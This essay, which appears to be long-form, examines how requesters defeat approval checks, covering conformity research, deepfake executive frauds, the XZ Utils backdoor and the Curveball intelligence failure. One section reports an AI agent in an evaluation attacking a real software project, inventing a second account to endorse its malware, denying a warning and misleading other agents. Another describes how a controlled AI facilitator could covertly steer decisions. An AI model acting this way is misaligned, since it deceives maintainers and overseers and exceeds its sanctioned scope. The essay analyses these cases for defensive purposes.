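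Because the assistant manager had work to do, the caller had her bring in other people to guard the employee. One co-worker refused the caller's instructions and left, but the call went on. The assistant manager's fiancé then came in and obeyed, and he later went to prison for abusing the employee. After the fiancé left the restaurant, the caller asked for someone else. A maintenance worker refused and told the assistant manager that something was wrong. She phoned the restaurant's manager, who had not been speaking to any police officer, and the caller hung up.

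The co-worker's refusal kept him from taking part but didn't stop the caller, who could replace him, much as a requester turned down by one manager can try another. The maintenance worker's refusal worked because he took his doubt to the person in charge, who then made a call of her own. She could have made that call in the first ten minutes, but it seemed unnecessary because the caller claimed to be talking to the manager already. Fraudsters who impersonate executives rely on a similar reluctance to call the real executive.

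Under an institution's rules, a refusal should stop the request for everyone until someone has investigated the reason, and the requester should have no say in who replaces the person who refused.

### The captain of B-59

The best-known story of a refusal under pressure comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering from heat and bad air.

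Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was travelling on B-59 and held the same rank as Savitsky. According to Orlov, Arkhipov helped calm the captain, and the submarine surfaced.

The evidence is weak that three officers had to agree before a launch and that Arkhipov alone voted no, though many retellings include both details. Orlov described the captain losing his temper, consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, and then deciding to surface, rather than being outvoted. Officers from the other submarines have doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing, and their memories differ on what their orders allowed. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov dwelt on the minutes after B-59 surfaced, when American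 aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it, and a captain might have concluded that he was under attack.

B-59 is therefore not proof that a three-person rule prevented a nuclear launch. If Orlov was right, it is better evidence for the value of informal dissent. Arkhipov did not depend on Savitsky for orders or promotion, and he disagreed before anything irreversible happened. Milgram's participants also stopped when two experimenters of equal standing disagreed. But Arkhipov was on that submarine by chance. An institution that wants the same protection has to choose a second approver from outside the first one's chain of command.

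Savitsky was also a frightened man who had drawn the wrong conclusion, not a persuader in the sense used here. A calm colleague could change his mind, but calming someone down won't work if they already know that their request is bad.

### One dissenter in a group

People can also give way to a group that has no authority over them. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one member of each group were working for Asch, and in most rounds these members gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but those facing a unanimous majority gave its wrong answer about 37% of the time.

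When one of Asch's assistants broke from the others and gave the correct answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. Their errors also fell, to 9%, in a variation where the dissenter chose a line that was even further off than the majority's choice. Participants seem to have conformed less because the majority was no longer unanimous.

Asch's 1955 article in *Scientific American* also describes what happened when participants lost an ally. When the ally joined the majority halfway through, participants' errors rose to about the level seen when they had no ally at all. When the ally left the room instead, errors rose much less. A persuader would therefore gain more from converting a dissenter in front of the others than from having the dissenter removed from the decision. This is another reason to require anyone who changes a refusal to an approval to name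 the new fact that prompted the change.

Asch's students had nothing at stake and could see the right answer, but approvers usually can't see it, which should make them rely on one another more. Conformity also appears in skilled work. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* cites an experiment in which most medical trainees put a needle into the wrong part of a model knee after seeing earlier needle holes there. In another, most medical and nursing students reported false vital signs after hearing other people report them. AI models can conform to one another in a similar way.

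Nobody spoke to the trainees or pressured them. They saw the needle holes others had left, much as a fourth approver sees three signatures on a form. Asch also found that participants conformed much less when they could write their answers privately, so some of them had been hiding their opinions rather than changing them. Having approvers record their decisions before seeing anyone else's would reveal some of the doubts they might otherwise hide.

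### Facts that never reach the table

A group whose members all speak honestly can still miss what one of them knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by having groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers gave everyone the facts against that candidate but divided many of the facts in his favour among the members. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him, although their members together still had all the facts.

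Researchers call this arrangement a hidden profile. Members tend to discuss what they all already know, partly because others can confirm it. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod later reviewed 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information.

A persuader benefits from this without doing anything. Suppose that all the approvers of the $20 million payment have read the same persuasive memo, while one clerk knows that the supplier's telephone number stopped working last week. The group will probably spend most of the meeting discussing the memo. Asking each person in turn what they know that isn't in the file would be more likely to reveal the problem with the number than asking "Does anyone have concerns?"

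### Real and assigned dissent

Some institutions try to guarantee disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's preferred choice. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a member who sincerely disagreed with groups containing one whom the researchers had told to disagree. Sincere dissent led the other members to think of more solutions, and more original ones. The assigned advocate did less well even when the group knew that the advocate really held the assigned view.

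This is probably because people discount an argument when they know the speaker would have made it anyway. A sincere dissenter also takes a social risk, which makes others wonder what that person has seen. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that appointed advocates may still face ostracism for challenging powerful members, and that they cannot raise doubts nobody has told them about.

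Nemeth's team measured how people thought, not whether they reached the right decision, so their work doesn't show that devil's advocates are useless. An advocate who must find at least one checkable fact against a payment might find the forged contract. But an approver who is held responsible for losses but not for lost business is probably a better source of dissent, because that person doesn't have to pretend to worry about a new supplier.

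### AI as a facilitator

AI systems can now do some of the work of a good chairperson. In an online experiment reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task. Each group used text chat to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. For each candidate, all three members saw the same four facts, and each member also saw two facts that the others did not. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate.

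In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator based on GPT-5 followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. After each new message, the system scored how useful each action would be and acted only if the best score was above 70 out of 100. The facilitator was not given the facts about the candidates or the correct choice. It wrote to everyone at once in some groups and to each member privately in others.

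| Condition | Groups | All three members chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 46 | 15 (32.6%) |
| Private messages to each member | 46 | 26 (56.5%) |
| Public messages to the group | 46 | 26 (56.5%) |

This is a large improvement, and the system couldn't have pushed groups toward the right answer because it didn't have it. With so few groups, the results are consistent with anything from a slight benefit to a very large one. Córdova and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI facilitation led groups to share more information but didn't reliably make them more accurate.

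The groups still did not share most of their private knowledge. Groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate. This rose to 2.3 with public facilitation and to 1.9 with private facilitation, an increase that could be due to chance. Better sharing therefore may not explain all of the gain.

Part of the effect may have come from agreement, because the researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Facilitated groups sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice, and they were much more likely to vote unanimously. More agreement is useful when the majority is right. But in an institution that requires unanimity, the last holdout may be the only person the persuader hasn't convinced, and a facilitator that helps groups agree could make that person more likely to give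 in.

The task was also easier than one a persuader would set up, because each member started out favouring a different candidate and so the groups disagreed from the beginning. A persuader would try to start everyone on the same wrong answer. Córdova and colleagues expect that aligning the members' first preferences would make the task harder, and nobody knows whether the facilitator would still help. The facilitator's devil's advocate messages might matter more in such groups, but the experiment tested all three kinds of message together, so we can't tell what each one contributed.

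### AI that speaks for the dissenter

A facilitator can prompt a quiet junior employee to speak, but the employee may be quiet because speaking is dangerous. Lee and colleagues built a system for this situation and tested it with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three people in senior roles and one in a junior role, whom the researchers set up as the outnumbered dissenter.

In one design, the AI posted its own counterarguments in the chat at regular intervals, usually as questions. In the other, the junior member could also send the AI a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. Because the AI was already raising objections, the seniors could not tell which ones came from their colleague. With an ordinary anonymous channel, the group learns that someone disagrees, and in a group of four it is easy to guess who.

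The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and participants more satisfied. The private channel got junior members to take part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied, the opposite of what the designers had expected. Perhaps they disliked watching the group dismiss opinions they couldn't defend as their own. Lee and colleagues warn that such systems may lead groups to discount human dissent.

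These results show how people felt, but not whether the groups made better decisions. In approvals, the disguise could also weaken a real warning. Nemeth's work suggests that dissent has more force when others know that someone means it, and the seniors could dismiss a colleague's warning as another of the machine's routine objections. If a clerk has rung the supplier's number and found it dead, the others need to know that a person made the call. It would be safer to let the clerk report privately to someone outside the group who can stop the payment and check the number.

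### A facilitator is also a channel

A persuader who controlled the facilitator could exploit every power that makes it useful. The facilitator could summarise the discussion just after someone had argued for approval, prompt the members who sounded favourable but not the doubtful clerk, and play devil's advocate only when the group was about to refuse. None of these steps requires a false statement, and each would look like ordinary chairing. Keeping the case file from the system, as Córdova and colleagues did, stops it from producing its own assessment of the case but doesn't stop someone from instructing it to favour one side. Nobody has yet tested how well a group would notice this kind of steering.

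A facilitator who can message approvers privately could tell each one something different without the others knowing. In the hiring experiment, the same number of groups reached the correct answer with private facilitation as with public, and participants rated the public version higher on nearly every question. Some who received private messages complained that the AI gave each member different responses. Institutions therefore have little reason to allow private facilitation for high-stakes decisions.

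The requester should not supply or configure the facilitator, and the approvers should be able to compare its summaries with the full record of what people said. The institution can also decide in advance when the facilitator must object. For example, it can require the facilitator to challenge any group that is about to approve an irreversible payment, and never to argue against a refusal. This will sometimes delay an honest customer, but a persuader who gains control of the facilitator will have to break a visible rule to make it argue for the payment.

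## One actor posing as several people

Asch's participants thought they were disagreeing with several other students, but those students were all following Asch's instructions. A persuader can deceive an approver in a similar way by posing as several people. Someone who wants the $20 million payment sent can request it as the chief executive, confirm it as a lawyer and follow up as a colleague in the treasury. An employee who hears from all three will probably believe that three people agree.

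A bank's payment software ties each formal approval to one employee's login. But employees often rely on phone calls and emails when deciding whether to approve, and nothing similar ties those to a particular person.

### What a confirmation is worth

A confirmation supports a request only if genuine requests get confirmed more often than bad ones. Suppose an approver gives an unusual request a 20% chance of being genuine, or odds of 1 to 4, and a colleague with no connection to the requester then checks it. If such a colleague would confirm 90% of genuine requests and 10% of bad ones, a confirmation multiplies the odds by nine, raising them to 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. If three such colleagues judged the request separately and all confirmed it, the chance would rise above 99%.

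Now suppose the requester supplies all three voices. A fraudster can produce a confirmation whenever one would help, so bad requests arrive with confirmations at least as often as good ones. The three voices therefore leave the chance that the request is good at about 20%, but an approver who takes them for unconnected people will put it above 99%.

One call to the right person does much better. Suppose the approver calls the chief executive on the number in the company's records. If the chief executive would confirm 95% of genuine requests and mistakenly confirm 1% of an impostor's, a yes raises the chance that the request is genuine from 20% to 96%. These percentages are illustrative, but the comparison holds for a wide range of them because it depends on whether the requester could have produced the confirmation.

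Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced the term in 2002 and showed that a network of strangers who vouch for one another can't reliably prevent such attacks. A trusted authority has to check identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about each participant's resources.

How hard it is to obtain an extra identity matters more than how many endorsers an institution requires. If endorsers need only an email address, a persuader can produce five endorsements in a few minutes more than it takes to produce one. If each endorser must be an employee the institution already knows, the persuader needs five real people to agree. The persuader then again faces the risk of recruiting accomplices, which the designers of dual authorisation relied on.

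### Three false voices at Fideuram

In February 2026 fraudsters stole €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. An impostor then telephoned to confirm the request, using AI to copy the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. Molesini told the finance department to arrange the transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

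La Verità's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram. Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* reports that, on the same day, somebody also posed as Fideuram's own chief executive, contacted the head of treasury and said that Molesini would call about "urgent and confidential" transfers.

The chairman and the head of treasury each thought they had heard from two people. Both of the chairman's contacts were fake. The head of treasury heard from a fake chief executive and then from the real chairman, who believed what he was saying. The chairman was probably the fraudsters' most effective messenger, because his voice, manner and telephone number were all genuine.

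The story also gave the chairman an innocent reason for secrecy. According to La Verità, the false chief executive said Intesa could not buy a certain foreign bank directly and that a leak might bring in the market regulator. This seemed plausible because another deal had collapsed after leaks a few months earlier.

Out-of-band verification was the first check to fail. The WhatsApp message did not come from the chief executive's usual number, and neither news report mentions anyone calling the chief executive or the lawyer on a known number. La Verità points out that either call could have ended the fraud.

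The role of the bank's internal approvals is less clear. Reuters describes none between the chairman's instruction and the transfers, and La Verità reports that the levels of authorisation involved have not been established. Molesini was a non-executive chairman without operational duties, so staff should have questioned an order from him to move €95 million. If several employees did approve the transfers, they may all have relied on the chairman's word, and their approvals would then have provided little additional checking.

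Fideuram's monitoring detected the fraud only after the money had left the bank. Adnkronos' *Truffa da 36 milioni di euro su WhatsApp* reports that the bank's internal security systems raised the alarm quickly. A Chinese bank froze and returned about €40 million, and investigators found another €13 million in Portugal. Estimates of the amount still missing range from €36 million to €39.5 million. That money had already passed through a chain of accounts, and some of it had been converted into cryptocurrency.

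### A lawyer as the second voice

Fraudsters posed as lawyers before they could clone voices. The Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont lost $18.6 million in 2018 after false emails and contact from a supposed lawyer, according to La Verità. Dark Reading's *Deepfake Audio Nabs $35M in Corporate Heist* describes a 2020 case in which a branch manager believed that a director had telephoned and that both the director and a US lawyer had written about an acquisition. Jonathan Ghertler impersonated leaders of two Manhattan investment firms, according to *Recidivist Defendant Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. During the federal investigation, he also posed as a partner in a global law firm when speaking to agents by telephone.

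A lawyer is a convincing second person to impersonate because companies use outside lawyers for acquisitions, and those lawyers ask for secrecy. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* summarises New York prosecutors' indictment of three men, unsealed on 5 November 2026. The indictment alleges that the men and others targeted thousands of businesses between July 2024 and February 2026 and stole about $129 million. A fake chief executive, sometimes with an AI-generated voice or face, would allegedly tell an employee about a confidential deal and refer them to a fake lawyer. The defendants are presumed innocent, and lawyers for one have denied that he was involved.

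The group allegedly used the names of real lawyers in the European offices of large firms. An employee who looked one up would have confirmed that the partner existed, but not that the partner was the person on the phone. To check that, the employee would have had to call the firm's switchboard and ask for the partner by name.

One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for the fake lawyer's calls. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* reports that it included lines to keep victims from discussing the calls with colleagues. One actor posing as several people is convincing only as long as the employee hears from no one else. A colleague might have known, for example, that the chief executive was on holiday.

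In October 2024 the group allegedly persuaded an employee of a major New York investment bank to authorise a transfer of about $2.85 million. The bank's back office stopped it before the money left. Separation of duties worked as intended, because different people were responsible for authorising the payment and releasing it. Biometric Update doesn't report what made the back office suspicious, but the staff there had presumably not spent an hour on the telephone with someone posing as the chief executive, so they could assess the payment without having heard the story used to justify it.

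The indictment also lists six successful thefts, from organisations including two hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company, which total about $32 million, or an average of $5.3 million each. If that average was typical, $129 million would represent about 24 thefts among thousands of targets, a success rate of around 1% or less. The prosecutors may have listed the largest thefts, in which case there were more than 24 and the success rate was higher. Either way, most of the targeted companies seem to have lost nothing, although many may have ignored the first message. Even a low success rate can make this kind of fraud profitable, because each attempt costs so little and one success brings in millions.

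### Familiar faces at Arup

The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to fraudsters in 2024. Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* calls this the defining case of deepfake financial fraud. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call that seemed to include the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake, and then made a series of transfers to the fraudsters' accounts.

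According to the Hong Kong police, the employee had initially suspected fraud because the first message asked for a secret transaction. The video call removed that doubt. Seeing a colleague's face is normally better evidence than reading an email, and seeing several faces feels better still. But the fraudsters had arranged the call, so each added face took them some preparation and gave the employee no new evidence. Recognizing colleagues is a check that staff use without thinking of it as one, and here it failed.

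An institution can be deceived on a video call that it requested if a fraudster controls who joins. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged three people with defrauding a telecommunications company, partly by collecting the salary of an employee who had left in 2020. When human resources staff in Malaysia asked to see this employee on video, the defendants allegedly had an impostor join the call and use an AI program to appear with the employee's face.

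Such attempts are now common. In a Gartner survey cited by Help Net Security, 41% of chief information security officers reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the previous year, and 36% reported one on a video call. These figures include attempts that caused no loss, and they depend on the officers recognising deepfakes.

### A signature in Singapore

A healthcare firm in Singapore nearly made the same mistake in 2026. The Straits Times' *‘Do it now’* describes a Microsoft Teams group chat in which scammers posed as the firm's chairman and its managing director. They asked the chief financial officer for financial statements and then for a transfer of 120,000 Singapore dollars. She was ready to comply. A director of the firm asked the newspaper how anybody could reject a request from the two most prominent people in the company.

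The payment did not go through because the firm's rules required a signed paper payment slip before any transfer. The chief financial officer discovered the impersonation when she spoke to the real managing director, who had given no such instruction.

This rule protected the Singapore firm's money even though its officer apparently had no doubts until late on. The Arup employee did have doubts, but lost them. A rule that applies to every payment doesn't depend on an employee becoming suspicious at the right moment.

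A signature that arrives with a request offers little protection, because the requester could have forged it. The Fideuram fraudsters sent the chairman a power of attorney that appeared to carry the chief executive's signature. A signature on the firm's own slip offers more protection if a second person has to sign, because that person then learns about the payment. If the deceived officer could have signed alone, the slip would only have slowed her down.

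Singapore's police recorded 262 scams of this type in the first half of 2026, up from 156 a year earlier, and losses rose from 19.5 million to 57.3 million Singapore dollars. The average loss rose from about 125,000 to 219,000 dollars. The figures don't separate cases with cloned voices from those with ordinary forged emails, so they can't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

### Trust among strangers

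A company knows who its chief executive is and has their phone number. In many open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, the maintainers (volunteers who decide which changes to accept) may know contributors only by their account names.

XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools included in many Linux systems. For years a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. During 2022 other accounts, with no visible history in the project, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin had said his health limited what he could do. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and eventually Jia Tan was publishing the releases. In February 2024 one of those releases contained a backdoor that could have let its owner take control of many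 servers.

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan or proved that the same person or group ran the complaining accounts. Most people who have studied the case think the same person or group did run them, because the accounts showed little interest in anything else and went quiet once Jia Tan had the role.

The accounts' demand for a second maintainer was reasonable. The project was widely used and its only maintainer was overworked, so an auditor would have recommended the same thing. If the usual reading is right, the persuader created the demand for another approver and then supplied the candidate. When the persuader is one of the two approvers, dual authorisation protects the project only if the other checks their work as carefully as a stranger's, and few people keep doing that for two years with a helpful colleague.

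No planned check caught the backdoor. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was measuring the performance of other software when he happened to notice that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He could trace the delay to XZ Utils only because he was able to inspect the software. By then the backdoored release had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few machines in ordinary use.

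Checking passports would probably have removed the complaining accounts, but it might not have stopped Jia Tan, since an organisation that can spend two years on a false contributor may also be able to provide identity documents. It would also drive away honest volunteers who prefer to use pseudonyms. An easier defence is to ignore how many strangers ask for something. If one account complains that releases are slow, the maintainer can check whether that is true, and the answer doesn't depend on how many other accounts repeat the complaint.

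AI may shorten the years of work that such an operation needs. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an AI agent that used the name Kai Gritun. In two weeks it opened more than 100 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Well-known projects accepted some of them, and the agent didn't disclose that it was not human. It also emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, citing the accepted changes as proof of competence. Apostol doesn't report anything malicious in the code, and having a few changes accepted doesn't give an account the authority to publish releases. But one operator could run many such accounts at once, and some of them might later vouch for the others.

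### An AI agent with a second account

In July 2026 an AI agent, without being told to, tried something faster and cruder than the XZ operation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the case in its *Incident Report*. AISI was testing how well seven models could solve security challenges on simulated networks, and in 10 of 122 runs agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

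In that effort, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project that it seems to have mistaken for part of its task. It then created a second account, which posed as another person and endorsed the change, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026).

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a University of Texas at Dallas student outside the project, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent denied it, then used its second account to say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. From the first account, it thanked the second for its independent verification. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it was trying to make the comment look like "independent feedback rather than coordinated".

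Two accounts favoured the code and one opposed it, but the maintainer refused it. Demir had made a claim about what the code did, which anyone with the skill could test, while the false reviewer had only offered an assurance. A maintainer who looks for what they can check in each comment doesn't need to work out how many people wrote them.

The agent also left a notice for other AI agents, falsely claiming that the change had already been approved. The maintainer knew this was untrue, but an automated assistant with permission to carry out approved changes might not have. In another message, the agent invited agents in other runs to reuse its accounts, and some did. Accounts can therefore mislead, because one agent may hold several and several agents may share one.

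AISI's caveats limit what we can conclude about AI systems in ordinary use. Its staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs where one was available. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It found no evidence of real-world harm. It can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it is unsure when the agent understood that the people were real.

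In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the original run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These rates don't measure how often a model reaches that point.

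Experts disagree about what to call this. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved, because AISI asked a system to hack and it hacked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, is more worried that agents keep choosing routes their operators never authorised. Mitchell is right that the set-up made an attack likely, but no one had suggested inventing a second reviewer. The agent came up with that to get past an approver, and why it did so made little difference to the maintainer.

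AISI judged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier. That seems fair, since the project relied on a volunteer's refusal and a stranger's warning, and many small projects have nobody watching. A more patient persuader might also have given the second account a history before using it.

Projects can make the outcome depend less on vigilance by naming in advance the people whose approval counts. Anyone else may still comment, and a warning like Demir's should stop a change until a maintainer has looked into it. Endorsements from unknown accounts should not count toward approval, however many there are. Warnings and endorsements are treated differently because a false warning delays good code, while a false endorsement may let in malware. Persuaders could abuse the rule by flooding a project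 with false warnings, so maintainers must be able to dismiss a warning once they have tested it.

### What a call to the real person can stop

Calling the supposed sender on a known number would very probably have exposed the false executives at Fideuram, at Arup and in Singapore. The check works even against a perfect copy of the chief executive's voice, because the employee hangs up and dials the real executive. This is a considerable advantage over training people to spot deepfakes, which become harder to detect as they improve.

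The employee still has to call the right person. The table gives the likely answers, based on the published accounts, if Fideuram's head of treasury had made one call before sending the money.

| Person called | Likely answer | Fraud exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer, on a number supplied with the request | The deal is genuine | No |
| The chairman, on a known number | Yes, I gave the order | No |
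| Fideuram's chief executive, on a known number | I never contacted you about this | Yes |
| Intesa's chief executive, on a known number | There is no such deal | Yes |

The second row is what an ordinary call-back rule would require, because the chairman gave the instruction. He would have truthfully confirmed giving it, as Mrs Philipp did when Barclays rang her. If a superior has been deceived, out-of-band verification produces another false confirmation, which is persuasive because the employee has followed the procedure and reached the right person.

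A better rule requires the employee to trace the request to its source by asking, "Who asked you for this, and how did you check that it was them?" The chairman would have had to answer that the request came by WhatsApp from an unfamiliar number. Junior staff are unlikely to ask a chairman this on their own initiative, given how readily people defer to rank in experiments on obedience. If the question is on a form required for every large payment, they can ask it as a matter of routine.

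Secrecy can keep an employee from making the call. Some of the employees in the New York case allegedly signed confidentiality agreements first, and may have believed they weren't allowed to ask anyone. Real acquisitions also need secrecy, so a company can't treat it as proof of fraud. But the company can tell staff in advance that, whatever they have signed, they may always discuss a payment with one named person, such as the head of the legal department.

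A persuader may also claim that the chief executive is on a flight and can't be reached. The call-back rule must then hold the payment until the call is made. This will delay some genuine deals by a day, but if a company waives the rule for a €95 million payment to avoid that delay, a persuader can use the same excuse to get around it.

Calls to verify identity don't help when the person at the start of the chain is real and has been persuaded. If Intesa's actual chief executive had met a plausible seller, believed in the acquisition and ordered the transfer, the head of treasury could have called the chairman, the chairman could have called the chief executive, and everyone would have confirmed the order. The same would have happened if an AI adviser had talked the chief executive into the deal over several weeks.

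Persuaders will probably deceive real superiors more often as call-backs become common. Suppose that 80 of every 100 bad requests come from impostors and 20 from real superiors who have been deceived. A call-back rule that catches every impostor stops 80. If persuaders adapt until the split is even, the same rule stops 50, even if staff follow it every time. An institution that measures only how often staff make the call won't detect the decline.

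To stop a payment that a chief executive has been persuaded to order, somebody has to check the deal rather than the chief executive's identity. For an acquisition, the checker could ask the target bank's owners, using contact details that didn't come from the seller, whether they are selling and whether the account is theirs. The checker also needs the authority to hold the payment while the chief executive insists, truthfully, that the order is real.

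## One source behind every layer of review

Checking a deal instead of an executive's identity helps only if the checker has facts that the seller didn't supply. Reviewers can lack such facts without noticing. They may work for different agencies, hold different ranks and have no reason to lie, yet all depend on one person's word. American intelligence agencies made this mistake before the 2003 war in Iraq, and American financial regulators made it for 16 years with Bernard Madoff.

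### Curveball's story

In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. He said he had worked on them and had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 people. American agencies code-named him Curveball. He had made the story up, probably because he wanted permanent asylum.

The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, traced the story's path in 2005. According to its *Case Study* of Iraq, the German service questioned Curveball but would not let the Americans do so, saying that he would refuse to speak to them. German officials later told the Los Angeles Times that his information was often vague and mostly second-hand, and that they had made clear they could not verify it. By then they had reason to distance themselves from him, but a CIA message from January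 2003 supports their claim that they had made this clear.

The Germans passed what Curveball said to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon's intelligence agency that handles human sources. The service sent out almost 100 reports from him in less than two years without trying to find out whether he was truthful. Its officials considered it a "conduit" and thought analysts should validate sources.

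Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, compared the reports with satellite images and earlier intelligence and found them detailed and technically sound. American contractors reproduced the laboratory design the source described and found that it worked. But these checks could show only that such laboratories were possible. An engineer who had worked in the right government office could describe real buildings and a workable design even if nobody had built the laboratories.

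Satellite images did test the story. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that the images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. The analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. After United Nations inspectors searched for years and found no mobile laboratories, a CIA memorandum described this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. On that reasoning no search could count against Curveball, because finding nothing would only show that Iraq was good at hiding the laboratories.

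In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate. They had previously judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. Now they said with "high confidence" that it had them, and attributed their information on the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the laboratories, and three other informants had supplied one each. Defense HUMINT had already declared one of the three a fabricator but had not recalled his report, so analysts started using it again. Another took back his claim a year after the estimate.

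Readers outside the agencies could not see how much of the intelligence came from one man. The commission notes that a series of items on the same topic in the President's daily briefing could look like growing confirmation even when all came from the same source. Curveball's story also made analysts more confident in claims he had never made. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a programme, but they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

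### Where the doubts stopped

Several people doubted Curveball before the war, and some had evidence of their own. A Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him in May 2000 and noticed that he seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but that it was inclined to believe much of what he said. The WINPAC analysts knew about both warnings but kept their confidence in him.

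The most serious warning came at a lunch in the autumn of 2002, when the head of the CIA division that dealt with the German service asked the service's representative for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative answered that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny saying so if asked. The division chief says he told colleagues but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. He did not learn until early 2003 that Curveball was the main source.

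In December an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to decide how far to trust Curveball. One of the division's managers argued that nobody had properly vetted him and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. A WINPAC analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and looked to her for answers. His memorandum the next day said that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after an exhaustive review, and it left out most of the doubts.

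The manager says she then took her concerns to the head of CIA operations, who told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should decide. He does not remember the meeting but agrees he would have left the decision to the analysts. Defense HUMINT had done the same nearly three years earlier. Everyone else therefore relied only on the analysts, who had never met the source.

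Accounts differ about the last days before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The division chief says he warned McLaughlin in person and mentioned the problem to the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin and Tenet deny hearing any such warning. The commission could not settle the matter, but it found that criticism of Curveball became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. Powell spent days removing doubtful claims from the speech but still used Curveball's story, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had told him about the doubts.

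The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, and mostly blamed their assumption that Iraq must be hiding weapons. That seems right about the analysts, but the approach of war may have affected how hard people pressed their doubts. When the officer who had met Curveball put his concerns in writing the day before the speech, a CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said. The manager later said this was only an impression from the newspapers.

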